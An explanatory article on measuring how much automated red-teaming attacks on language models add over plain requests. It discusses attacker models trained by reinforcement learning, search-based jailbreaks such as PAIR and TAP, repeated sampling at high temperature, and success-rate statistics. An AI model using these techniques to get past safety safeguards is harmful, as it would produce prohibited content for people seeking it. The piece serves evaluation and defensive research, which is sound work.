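# How much an automated red-teaming attack adds over an untuned model

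## The parts of a red-teaming pipeline and the question of credit

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. An attack on a language model is usually a text input that makes the model write something it should not, such as instructions for a crime, an insult or somebody's private phone number. Attacks on models that can act on a computer can do more harm. In a prompt injection, for example, a sentence planted in a web page may lead the model to send its user's files to a stranger. Specialists have long written such inputs by hand. In automated red teaming, a second language model writes them.

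The main reason to automate red-teaming is scale. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the post introducing the company's attack model of the same name, describes human exercises as slow to design and run. They also yield far fewer successful attacks than developers need to train the next model to resist them.

Red teaming used to produce mainly examples of failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it increasingly produces a number, the attack success rate, which people use to rank models by safety and attack methods by strength. The attack method may account for only part of that rate. Some successes may occur because the target would have misbehaved if asked plainly, some because of the number of tries, and some because of the ordinary skill the attacking model had before anyone trained it to attack.

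### What the models are

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from a saved set of weights, called a checkpoint. Instruction training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests, and refusal training teaches it to turn down harmful ones. Most chat models have had both, in varying amounts. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the makers of Mistral 7B Instruct took no specific safety measures, but the model still refuses direct requests for egregious things.

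A program usually writes a reply by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature setting adjusts those probabilities before each draw. A high temperature flattens them, which makes the text more varied, and a low temperature sharpens them. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead. Under sampling, a model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply with the same request on the next.

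### One attempt, from behaviour to verdict

An attempt begins when the tester picks a behaviour, meaning a specific output to obtain from the target model. The attacker model receives a description of the behaviour and writes an input, and the target answers it. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether the answer counts as the behaviour. Many pipelines run this as a loop, in which the attacker sees the target's answer and revises its input.

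The judge needs a standard for what counts as a successful attack. HarmBench, a benchmark of 510 behaviours by Mazeika and colleagues, counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to carry out the behaviour, so buggy malicious code counts but mere discussion of the behaviour does not. This standard is meant to measure the target's safeguards separately from its competence, since a model that tried to comply but did so badly would otherwise look safe. For most behaviours, the judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, which agreed with human labels about 93% of the time.

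They define the attack success rate for one behaviour as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the behaviour, *g* the attack method and *f* the target model. The method produces *N* test cases, *x*₁ to *x*_N, which are inputs meant to elicit *y*. The target's answer to test case *i*, cut off after *T* tokens, is *f_T*(*x_i*). The judge *c* compares that answer with *y* and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The sum of these scores divided by *N* is the share of test cases that succeeded, so three successes in five give 0.6. A benchmark's overall figure is the average of this share over its behaviours.

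The choices made for *T* and *f* both affect the success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing *T* could shift the rate by up to 30% under the string-matching judges common in earlier work, so they fixed it at 512. Here *f* uses greedy decoding, so each test case gets exactly one answer. If the target samples its answers instead, a tester can submit the same input fifty times and count one success as enough. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading because researchers report the share of goals met, and each goal may have been tried with one attack or several hundred. A rate should therefore be reported with its number of tries, as in ASR@1 or ASR@50.

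The formula also has no term for what would have happened without *g*. The method enters the right-hand side only through the test cases it generated, and every success among them is credited to the method.

### Perez and colleagues' four attackers

Work on automated red-teaming usually starts from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022). They attacked a chatbot made from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model, and a hand-written prompt that made it converse. The faults they looked for included leaked training data, real people's contact details and unfair talk about particular groups (DeepMind, 2022). They compared attackers on offensive language. The attacker was Gopher under a different prompt, and the judge was a smaller Gopher fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies.

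The team built each later attacker from an earlier one. The zero-shot attacker received only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, with no hint that the questions should provoke. It wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 drew an offensive reply. The few-shot attacker's prompt also included five of those questions as examples, with a preference for ones that had drawn offensive replies. For the supervised attacker, the team fine-tuned Gopher on the successful zero-shot questions. The reinforcement-learning attacker started from the supervised one and received a reward that rose with the judge's confidence that the reply was offensive. A penalty kept its output close to what its starting model would have written, and the team tried three strengths of that penalty. For comparison, the team also ran questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

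| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (%) | Questions themselves offensive (%) | Overlap among questions (Self-BLEU; higher = more alike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 2.3 | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 7.1 | 44.3 |
| Supervised | 8.7 | 9.0 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9 | 13.5 | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7 | 19.5 | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3 | 18.9 | 84.4 |
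| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 35.6 | 48.5 |
| Zero-shot, 7-billion-parameter Gopher | 4.3 | 4.8 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot, same small model, strongest preference for past successes | 13.4 | 36.1 | 33.7 |

Most of the rise from 3.7% for the zero-shot attacker to 42.3% for the weak-penalty version comes from reinforcement learning. The weak-penalty version gains 38.6 percentage points over the zero-shot attacker and 33.6 over the supervised attacker it started from. The strong-penalty version gains 10.2 and 5.2 points over the same two baselines, so measuring from the supervised attacker roughly halves the gain credited to reinforcement learning.

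Putting five examples in the prompt doubled the zero-shot rate without changing any weights, and fine-tuning on the successes added one more percentage point. The last row makes it even harder to credit training for the gains. A model one-fortieth the size, with no attack training, reached 13.4% when its prompt relied heavily on past successes, about the same rate as the large model after reinforcement learning with a strong penalty. The small model got there differently, though, since more than a third of its questions were themselves offensive.

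In the run that reached 42.3%, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found one question that worked and kept asking variations of it. The run reliably reproduced a real fault in the chatbot, but it is a less useful survey of the chatbot's faults than the rate suggests.

### Attackers since then

Later designs are much more complex but fall into roughly the same families. A prompted attacker is an ordinary model instructed to write attacks, sometimes with a list of known techniques in its prompt. A search procedure adds a program around such a model to decide what to try next. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), for example, a coding agent rewrote the attack program itself while a fixed harness scored each version. Attackers trained on examples or preferences learn from past attempts that worked, or from pairs in which one attempt did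 better than the other. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning generate their own attempts and learn from the judge's score. *AutoPI* (2026) places many of the strongest recent prompt-injection attackers in this last family, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) applies the approach to goals not included in the attacker's training.

Other attacks don't use an attacker model. GCG, the best-known example, uses the target model's internals to optimise a string of tokens that it appends to the request.

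Most current systems combine several of these parts, and a single success rate measures their combined effect. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore examines which components let an attack discover more under a fixed query budget.

### Two meanings of "untuned"

A high success rate naturally raises the question of how an untuned model would have done. In the literature, "untuned model" can refer to either the target or the attacker, and Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) use it for both in *ASTPrompter*. They train their attacker against an "untuned defender", a target that has had pretraining but no safety training afterwards. They also include a baseline labelled "No tuning", in which an untuned model plays both attacker and target.

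The "untuned model" could mean, first, the target with no attack applied. The control is then to request the behaviour directly, with the same judge and as many tries as the attack had. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, includes this control under the name Direct Request. Behaviour that the target produces in response to a direct request should not be credited to the attack. But beating this control proves little about how good the attacker is. A target may refuse a direct request but comply with any competent rewording, in which case an extensively trained attacker would beat the control by a wide margin even though its training had contributed nothing.

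If the untuned model is the attacker before its attack training, the control is that same checkpoint, run with the same search procedure, target and budget. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement, makes a comparison of this kind. The researchers started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5's weights, then compared it with a frozen GPT-5.5 in the same harness on ten data-theft tasks. OpenAI says the purpose was to study the effect of the training procedure. The announcement also reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training because the humans lacked GPT-5.5's abilities as well as GPT-Red's training.

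The second control, the untuned attacker, can also be misleading. If the target complies with nearly everything, the trained and untuned attackers will both score high, and the gap between them will be close to zero. Without the plain request's score for comparison, a reader could mistake this for a failure of training, when the target was actually too compliant for training to make a difference.

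An "untuned" model in this sense may or may not have had instruction or refusal training. Perez and colleagues' untuned attacker was a base model, while GPT-5.5 is a finished product that its developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. A model with refusal training may refuse to write attacks, in which case part of what attack training adds is only the willingness to write them.

### An attack that reports 60%

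If an attack has a reported success rate of 60%, how much of that is due to the attack? HarmBench's results for its standard behaviours, which are self-contained text requests, include three cases with rates close to 60%.

An attacker model wrote test cases for the chat model Starling 7B without any optimisation against it, and 59.2% succeeded. The plain request succeeded 65.0% of the time, so the attack did slightly worse. On Mistral 7B, PAIR, a search procedure in which an attacker model keeps revising its prompt, succeeded 61.0% of the time. The plain request succeeded 46.0% of the time, so PAIR added 15 points. The third target was R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to withstand GCG. PAIR's 57.5% success rate on R2D2 was the lowest attack rate of the three, but it was 56.5 points above the plain request's 1.0%.

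So nearly all of the success on R2D2 came from using the attack. None of it came from training the attacker, since PAIR only prompts its attacker. Simple rewording was not enough, since the unoptimised attacker from the Starling case reached only 1.6% on R2D2. PAIR's revisions are the likely cause, but PAIR also queries the target repeatedly as it revises, so the published rates cannot separate the effect of better prompts from that of more tries.

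## Defining added value before measuring it

PAIR's success rate on R2D2 was 56.5 points higher than the plain request's, but PAIR had many tries and the plain request had only one. Before crediting an attack with such a difference, a tester has to work out what each rate estimates.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured success rate like a poll result, as an estimate of an unknown number based on a sample. That number is the attack success probability, which has no definite value until the tester specifies a threat model with three parts. The success criterion states which answers really count as the behaviour. The goal distribution is the population of behaviours the tester cares about, from which the benchmark's list is a sample. The conditions cover what the attacker may know and what resources it may use, including whether it may build its attacks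 against the target itself or only against another model.

The tester also needs a rule for turning the results of several tries into one verdict per behaviour. If one success is enough, the attack success probability is

$$\alpha_N=\Pr_{r\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{1\le i\le N} s\big(f(\tau_i(r)),\,r\big)=1\right]$$

Here *r* is the plain request for a behaviour drawn from the goal distribution 𝒟, and *τ_i* is the attack's *i*-th way of rewriting it. The target *f* answers the rewritten request, and the criterion *s* returns 1 if the answer succeeds, so the maximum is 1 if any of the *N* answers succeeds. HarmBench's formula averages over the test cases instead, so the two can give very different numbers for the same set of answers.

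An experiment gives only an estimate because it never observes *s* or 𝒟 directly. It uses a judge in place of the criterion and a finite list of behaviours in place of the distribution.

Testers often leave the test conditions vague. Most jailbreaks (attacks meant to get past a model's refusals) have settings, such as the prompt template or the number of conversation rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) point out in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that success rates vary substantially with these settings, yet papers introducing a new attack often compare it with a single configuration of an older one. If the older attack is poorly configured, the new one looks better than it is.

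Chouldechova and colleagues use an imaginary clinical trial to explain what a fair comparison requires. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on standard care. The difference in survival between these patients is a fact. Claiming that future patients would also do better is an inference and needs a statistical test. Calling the treatment superior is a further judgement, which might also depend on side effects and cost.

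Now suppose the 65% were survival after two years and the 40% were still survival after three. More patients are alive after two years than after three whatever the treatment, so the comparison would be worthless however many patients were enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues call the missing property conceptual coherence, meaning that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing an attack's success in fifty tries with a control's success in one is the same mistake, and they find it in published jailbreak research.

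Their other requirement is measurement validity: the measured rate must track the probability it is supposed to estimate. A judge that makes more mistakes on one attack's outputs than on another's can make the measurement invalid, even if both attacks had the same number of tries. A precise criterion is also not necessarily a good one. In their example, a tester could define undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

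The control fits the same framework. If an attack is a transformation of the request, then "no attack" is the identity transformation, *τ*(*r*) = *r*. The same formula therefore gives the control's attack success probability, which also depends on *N*. Applying the identity *N* times means sending the unchanged request *N* times and counting a success if any answer succeeds.

Added value can then be written as

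$$\Delta_N=\alpha_N(\text{with the component})-\alpha_N(\text{without it})$$

where both terms share the target, the criterion, the behaviours and the budget.

### A ladder of controls

A fine-tuned attacker differs from a single plain request in at least four ways. It gets more tries, a model rewords the request, a search procedure may choose what to try next, and someone has trained the model to attack. A tester can separate these effects by running the setups in between. The rates below are invented and assume a target that samples its answers, with the same behaviours, judge and decoding settings throughout.

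| Setup | Invented success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain request, once | 4 |
| Plain request, 50 times | 18 |
| Untuned attacker, once | 15 |
| Untuned attacker, 50 times | 46 |
| Untuned attacker with a search procedure, 50 target queries | 58 |
| Fine-tuned attacker with the same search procedure, 50 target queries | 70 |

Each useful comparison changes one component and holds the others fixed:

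| Setup | Its control | Difference (points) | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, 50 times | Plain request, once | 14 | Asking again in the same words |
| Untuned attacker, once | Plain request, once | 11 | Rewording, on a single try |
| Untuned attacker, 50 times | Untuned attacker, once | 31 | More tries, each with a newly written prompt |
| Untuned attacker, 50 times | Plain request, 50 times | 28 | Rewording, at the full budget |
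| Untuned attacker with search | Untuned attacker, 50 times | 12 | Choosing the next prompt in light of earlier results |
| Fine-tuned attacker with search | Untuned attacker with search | 12 | Attack training |

A paper that compared the fine-tuned attacker's 70% with the 4% for a single plain request would report a gain of 66 points, but only 12 of those come from training. At the full budget, repeating the plain request adds 14 points, having an ordinary model reword it adds another 28, and the search adds another 12.

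Some neighbouring rows differ in more than one way, so the gap between them can't be attributed to a single change. The untuned attacker's single try scores 3 points below fifty plain requests, but the number of tries also fell from fifty to one, so the gap doesn't show that rewording hurts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report a real example of this problem in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. On the chat model Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt led a fixed science-fiction template by 32 points. They then gave the template five answers per behaviour instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which reduced its maximum number of answers from 25 to 5. The rewriting attack now trailed by 50 points. As they acknowledge, the experiment changed both the structure of the search and the number of answers, so it cannot isolate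 the effect of the limit on answers.

The last step of the ladder is also easy to get wrong. The untuned attacker needs the same instructions and examples as the fine-tuned one, or the difference will include the effect of a better prompt. If the fine-tuned attacker doesn't use a search procedure, its control is the untuned attacker with fifty independent tries, which scores 46% in the invented case, not 58%.

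The meaning of "the same budget" depends on what the tester counts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts every answer the target generates as one call. It records calls to the attacker model separately, because an attack can use fewer target calls by rewriting its prompt many times before submitting it. Two setups with fifty target calls each may therefore differ greatly in computation.

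They also found that which attack succeeds more often can depend on the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared TAP, a search in which an attacker model branches out from promising prompts, with Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request and needs no attacker model. With five target calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of behaviours and Best-of-N on 43.5%, but with a hundred calls, TAP reached 91.5% and Best-of-N 96.0%. A tester who runs the ladder only at fifty tries shouldn't assume that the same differences hold at five, and it's better to plot success rate across the whole range of tries where the logs allow it.

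### Points, ratios and shares

Even with the right control, the same pair of rates can look impressive or negligible depending on how the tester expresses the difference. Let *p*₀ be the control's success rate and *p*₁ the attack's. The usual options are:

- the difference in percentage points, *p*₁ − *p*₀
- the ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀
- the odds ratio, [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)], where odds are successes per failure
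- the share of the attack's successes attributable to it, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁
- the share of the control's failures that the attack converts into successes, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀)

The table applies all five to two invented cases and two real ones. The real cases come from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models on requests in eleven hazard categories, first as written and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The paper reports the difference in percentage points as the Resilience Gap. The overall gap was 7.57 points, from 11.08% for the original requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

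| Case | Control → attack (%) | Points | Ratio | Odds ratio | Attributable share of successes (%) | Failures converted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, low control | 1 → 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 90 | 9.1 |
| Invented, high control | 90 → 99 | 9 | 1.1 | 11 | 9.1 | 90 |
| MLCommons, violent crimes | 1.56 → 16.67 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 90.6 | 15.3 |
| MLCommons, hate | 17.71 → 21.79 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 5.0 |

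The two invented attacks gain the same 9 points and have the same odds ratio. By the ratio of success rates, the low-control attack looks about nine times as strong, even though it still fails on nine behaviours in ten. The high-control attack removes nine-tenths of the target's remaining refusals, but its ratio is only 1.1.

Ratios exaggerate an attack's effect when the control rate is close to zero. *What's the Risk*, a guide to medical statistics, notes that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 45% to 90% are both doublings. A small control rate is also hard to measure. For violent crimes, the MLCommons baseline rate of 1.56% represents three unsafe answers out of 192 (24 requests to each of eight models). Two more unsafe answers would have cut the ratio from 10.7 to 6.4, but the difference only from 15.1 to 14.1 percentage points. With no unsafe answers, the ratio would have been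 undefined.

The attributable share has the same weakness, since it equals one minus the inverse of the ratio. If the control never succeeds, an attack that succeeds on one behaviour in a thousand has an attributable share of 100%. That figure is correct as the fraction of successes due to the attack, but it doesn't measure how many successes there were.

At the other end of the scale, a high control rate leaves a ratio almost nowhere to go. It can never exceed 1/*p*₀, as *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* explains, so against a control of 80% even a perfect attack only reaches 1.25. Points shrink too. Suppose that an attack keeps every success the control would have had and also succeeds on a fraction *q* of the behaviours where the control fails. Then

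$$p_1=p_0+q(1-p_0),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_1-p_0=q(1-p_0)$$

If the attack converts 80% of the control's failures (*q* = 80%), it gains 80 points over a control of 0% but only 4 points over a control of 95%. The last column of the table shows the share of failures converted, found by solving for *q*.

Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces this measure to W. S. Abbott, an entomologist who proposed it in 1925 to measure the effect of insect sprays. Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, argued for its use in medicine in 1958. A harmful exposure can only harm people who would otherwise have been fine, so those people are the natural denominator. Similarly, an attack can only add successes where the control would have failed.

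Maple and colleagues note that hazards with high baselines have less room to rise, but this explains little of the gap between hate and violent crimes in the MLCommons results. The hate category started at 17.71%, which left more than 82 points of room. By this measure, which allows for that room, the attacks converted only 5.0% of failures for hate, compared with 15.3% for violent crimes. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the requests models refuse most reliably have the most refusal behaviour to bypass.

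Both share measures assume that the attack only adds successes, but it may also lose some that the plain request would have obtained. In the MLCommons category for sexual content, the unsafe rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67% under attack, which makes the attributable share negative. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may not have understood the disguised requests, or may have recognised the disguise and refused, though judge error could also be responsible.

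An overall gain can also hide losses. Suppose the plain request obtains 20 behaviours out of 100 and the attack obtains 30. The formula attributes a third of the attack's successes to the attack. But if the attack lost 5 of the original 20, then 15 of its 30 successes were new, which is half. Recording the results of both the plain request and the attack for each behaviour reveals these losses, although if the target samples its responses, some losses will be due to chance on a single run.

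*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies medicine's main reporting guideline for randomised trials, calls for both an absolute and a relative effect when the outcome is yes or no, partly because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative one. Relative measures have the advantage of usually varying less between populations with different baselines, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of an earlier version of the guideline. For red teaming, the simplest solution is to publish *p*₀ and *p*₁ next to the difference in points, so that readers can calculate any of the other measures themselves.

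### Credit when components interact

In the invented ladder, rewording by the untuned attacker added 11 points with one try and 28 points with fifty. Both figures are correct, and they differ because extra tries help more when each one uses a new prompt. Rewording and repetition therefore add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. When components interact like this, the gain credited to each depends on the order in which the tester adds them.

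Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they divide a disease among its causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a study in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. Counting smoking first leaves the remaining 10.0% for dust. Counting dust first could split the same total differently.

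The ladder puts search before training, and each adds 12 points. Suppose the tester also runs the fine-tuned attacker fifty times without search, and it scores 66%. When training comes first, it adds 20 points, from 46% to 66%, and search then adds only 4. The total is 24 points either way. The tester can average the two orders to avoid favouring either, which gives 16 points to training and 8 to search.

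For *k* components, the average over all orders is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(B_i(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every order *π* of the components. *B_i*(*π*) is the set of components that come before component *i* in that order, and *v* is the success rate at a fixed budget with a given set of components switched on. Each bracket is the gain in success rate from adding component *i* after the components that precede it in one order.

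The result is known as the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. As *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) recounts, it is the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four conditions:

- The credits add up to the total gain.
- Two components that always contribute equally get equal credit.
- A component that never changes the result gets none.
- The credits for the sum of two scores are the sums of the credits for each. (For a tester, this means that averaging the credits over two targets gives the same answer as calculating them from the average success rate.)

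Many orders pass through the same combinations of components, so the tester runs each combination only once. Five components have 120 orders but only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) applied this calculation to five components of a language-model agent, including tool use, memory and planning. On a set of 100 mathematics questions, planning had a negative average credit, and the agent with all five components answered 24% correctly, compared with 43% for the best combination of three. An attack pipeline could also contain a component that lowers its success rate, and the overall rate would not reveal this.

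With many more components, running every combination becomes impractical. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) study risk factors for stroke. They average over a random sample of orders instead, and suggest drawing at least a thousand.

Some orders of adding an attack's components make no sense. The tester can't fine-tune an attacker before adding one, or use a search procedure that learns from earlier answers before allowing more than one try. The tester can leave those orders out and average each component's contribution over the rest. The averages still add up to the whole gain, because the contributions within each order add up to it exactly, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out for forecasting models.

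## How often the target does it without an attack

The simplest control is one plain request per behaviour, and its results vary widely. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 HarmBench requests once each to leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. At the other extreme, Starling 7B complied with 65.0% in HarmBench's own results.

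A high base rate can mean that the target is too compliant or that the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found many harmless requests in a list that Chu and colleagues wrote to compare 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The list has 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories that large providers' usage policies prohibit. Without any attack, the requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, the base rate was 80% or more.

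The adult-content category included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues also compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests asked whether the model could help with a campaign, without naming a candidate or a policy, so a vague "yes" could count as a success. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation when Chu and colleagues gave it the ten requests.

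Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. If a request asks for nothing prohibited, an answer to it doesn't show that an attack got past a safeguard.

The base rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Vicuna 7B and scored the answers three ways. The rate was 30% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 24% with a large language model as judge, and 4% with a fine-tuned classifier.

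Testers can avoid most of this problem by sending every request unaltered before running any attack, then reading the ones that succeed. They should remove requests that aren't prohibited from the list. They should report prohibited requests that the target fulfills anyway separately, as a finding about the target.

Removing the behaviours that a target shows without an attack can introduce a new error if the target samples its answers. Suppose a target complies with each of 100 prohibited requests one time in five. In one round of plain requests, it will comply with about 20. If the tester removes those and assumes a base rate of zero for the other 80, asking again will obtain about 16 of them. An "attack" that leaves the request unchanged would then appear to add 20 percentage points. The tester can avoid this by rerunning the control on the remaining behaviours.

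### From one try to many

Let *p* be the probability that one plain request obtains a given behaviour. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in } N \text{ tries})=1-(1-p)^N$$

The formula applies when the tester sends the same request repeatedly, in fresh conversations with the same settings. If a search procedure revises its prompt after each failure, *p* changes from try to try and the formula no longer applies.

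Under this formula, a behaviour with *p* = 1% has a 60% chance of appearing at least once in 90 tries and a 98% chance in 392.

The formula applies to one behaviour at a time, so using a benchmark's average rate in it can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose there are two sets of 100 behaviours. In set A, the target always complies with 20 requests and never with the other 80. In set B, it complies with each request one time in five.

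| | ASR@1 (%) | ASR@50 (%) | Behaviours obtained on all 50 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A: 20 always, 80 never | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Set B: each one time in five | 20 | 99.999 | practically 0 |

A tester who tries each request once would see the same 20% for both sets. Repeating the requests adds nothing for set A but obtains nearly everything for set B. The last column applies the rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a behaviour only if every attempt succeeds. That rule measures an attack's reliability, whereas ASR@*N* measures what an attacker can eventually get by retrying.

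For a given average, ASR@*N* is highest when all behaviours have the same *p*, as in set B. This is because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a behaviour well above the average gains less than one well below it loses. Real benchmarks fall between the two sets. Greedy decoding makes any benchmark more like set A, because the same request then gets the same answer every time. A control run with greedy decoding therefore gives almost no information about how well the target would resist repeated requests under sampling.

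### Estimating ASR@*k* from a log of tries

Running the plain request 50 times and recording only whether it ever succeeded gives one noisy yes or no per behaviour. Counting the successes gets more information from the same runs. The standard method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to programming problems. Codex, the paper's model, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred samples each.

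Suppose that a behaviour succeeded *c* times in *n* tries, and the tester wants its chance of success in *k* tries, where *k* is no larger than *n*. The estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* logged tries without including a success, and the denominator is the number of ways to choose any *k* of them. Their ratio is the share of possible *k*-try runs that would have failed. ASR@*k* is the average of the estimate over all behaviours.

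Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of substituting *c*/*n* for *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* is biased. With one success in 100 tries and *k* = 50, the shortcut gives 39%. The unbiased estimate is 50%, since a random half of the log has an even chance of containing the one success. The shortcut is too low on average, again because the curve flattens. An overestimate of *p* raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

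The method assumes that the tester fixed *n* in advance and ran every try. Many attack programs instead stop at the first success to save money. If that success comes at try *T*, then 1/*T* is a poor estimate of *p*, averaging about 4.7% for a behaviour whose true *p* is 1%. Logs from these programs still give ASR@*k* directly, as the share of behaviours whose first success came within *k* tries.

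Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on the number of tries. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. Higher temperatures produce more varied samples, which are worse on average but, over many tries, more likely to include one that works. For the same reason, a plain request sampled many times at a high temperature can succeed often enough to be mistaken for a powerful attack.

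### When the plain request rivals the attack

In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unaltered and varies the target's decoding settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG's optimised strings. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how each figure was produced. Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 answers per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps and then got a single answer with fixed settings.

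The 89% is close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% is a one-try rate. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would nearly always succeed at least once in 392 tries and nearly always fail in one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps had worked. The published figures don't show which method is better.

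They then tested whether the decoding settings mattered. For the same 100 requests, they drew 49 answers at every combination of settings and computed a one-try rate and a best-of-49 rate for each combination. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate increased with temperature.

The success rates of individual requests explain the difference. At low temperatures, many requests had practically no chance of success. Raising the temperature lowered the chance for many requests that had previously done well but lifted many others slightly above zero, so the average stayed roughly the same. Over 49 tries, however, a small chance on each try adds up, so the benchmark became less like set A and more like set B. Llama 2 7B Chat fit this pattern less well, and its one-try rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

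The third result from Chouldechova and colleagues compares plain requests with the 17 jailbreaks tested by Chu and colleagues, who allowed each jailbreak about 50 tries but the plain request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

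The 83% needs several caveats. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, although they expected the two to agree on most answers. Many of the 160 requests were harmless to begin with, and 31% had succeeded on the first try in the original study. The temperature is also far higher than most services use, and other work suggests it may even be too high for plain requests to succeed often. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B up to a thousand times each. They found that success peaked near a temperature of 1.0 and fell sharply above that, because the answers became incoherent. They used a different target and a stricter judge, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but some of the 83% may well be gibberish that the judge accepted.

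Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They sent it 50 plain requests from AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests, 100 times each. The model had complied with none of these requests when each was tried once.

| How Nguyen and colleagues scored the 100 answers per request | Requests with at least one success (%) |
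|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase | 100 |
| Classifier from Huang and colleagues' work | 80 |
| Qwen3 30B, following a detailed scoring guide | 50 |
| Informal reading by one of the team | about 42 |

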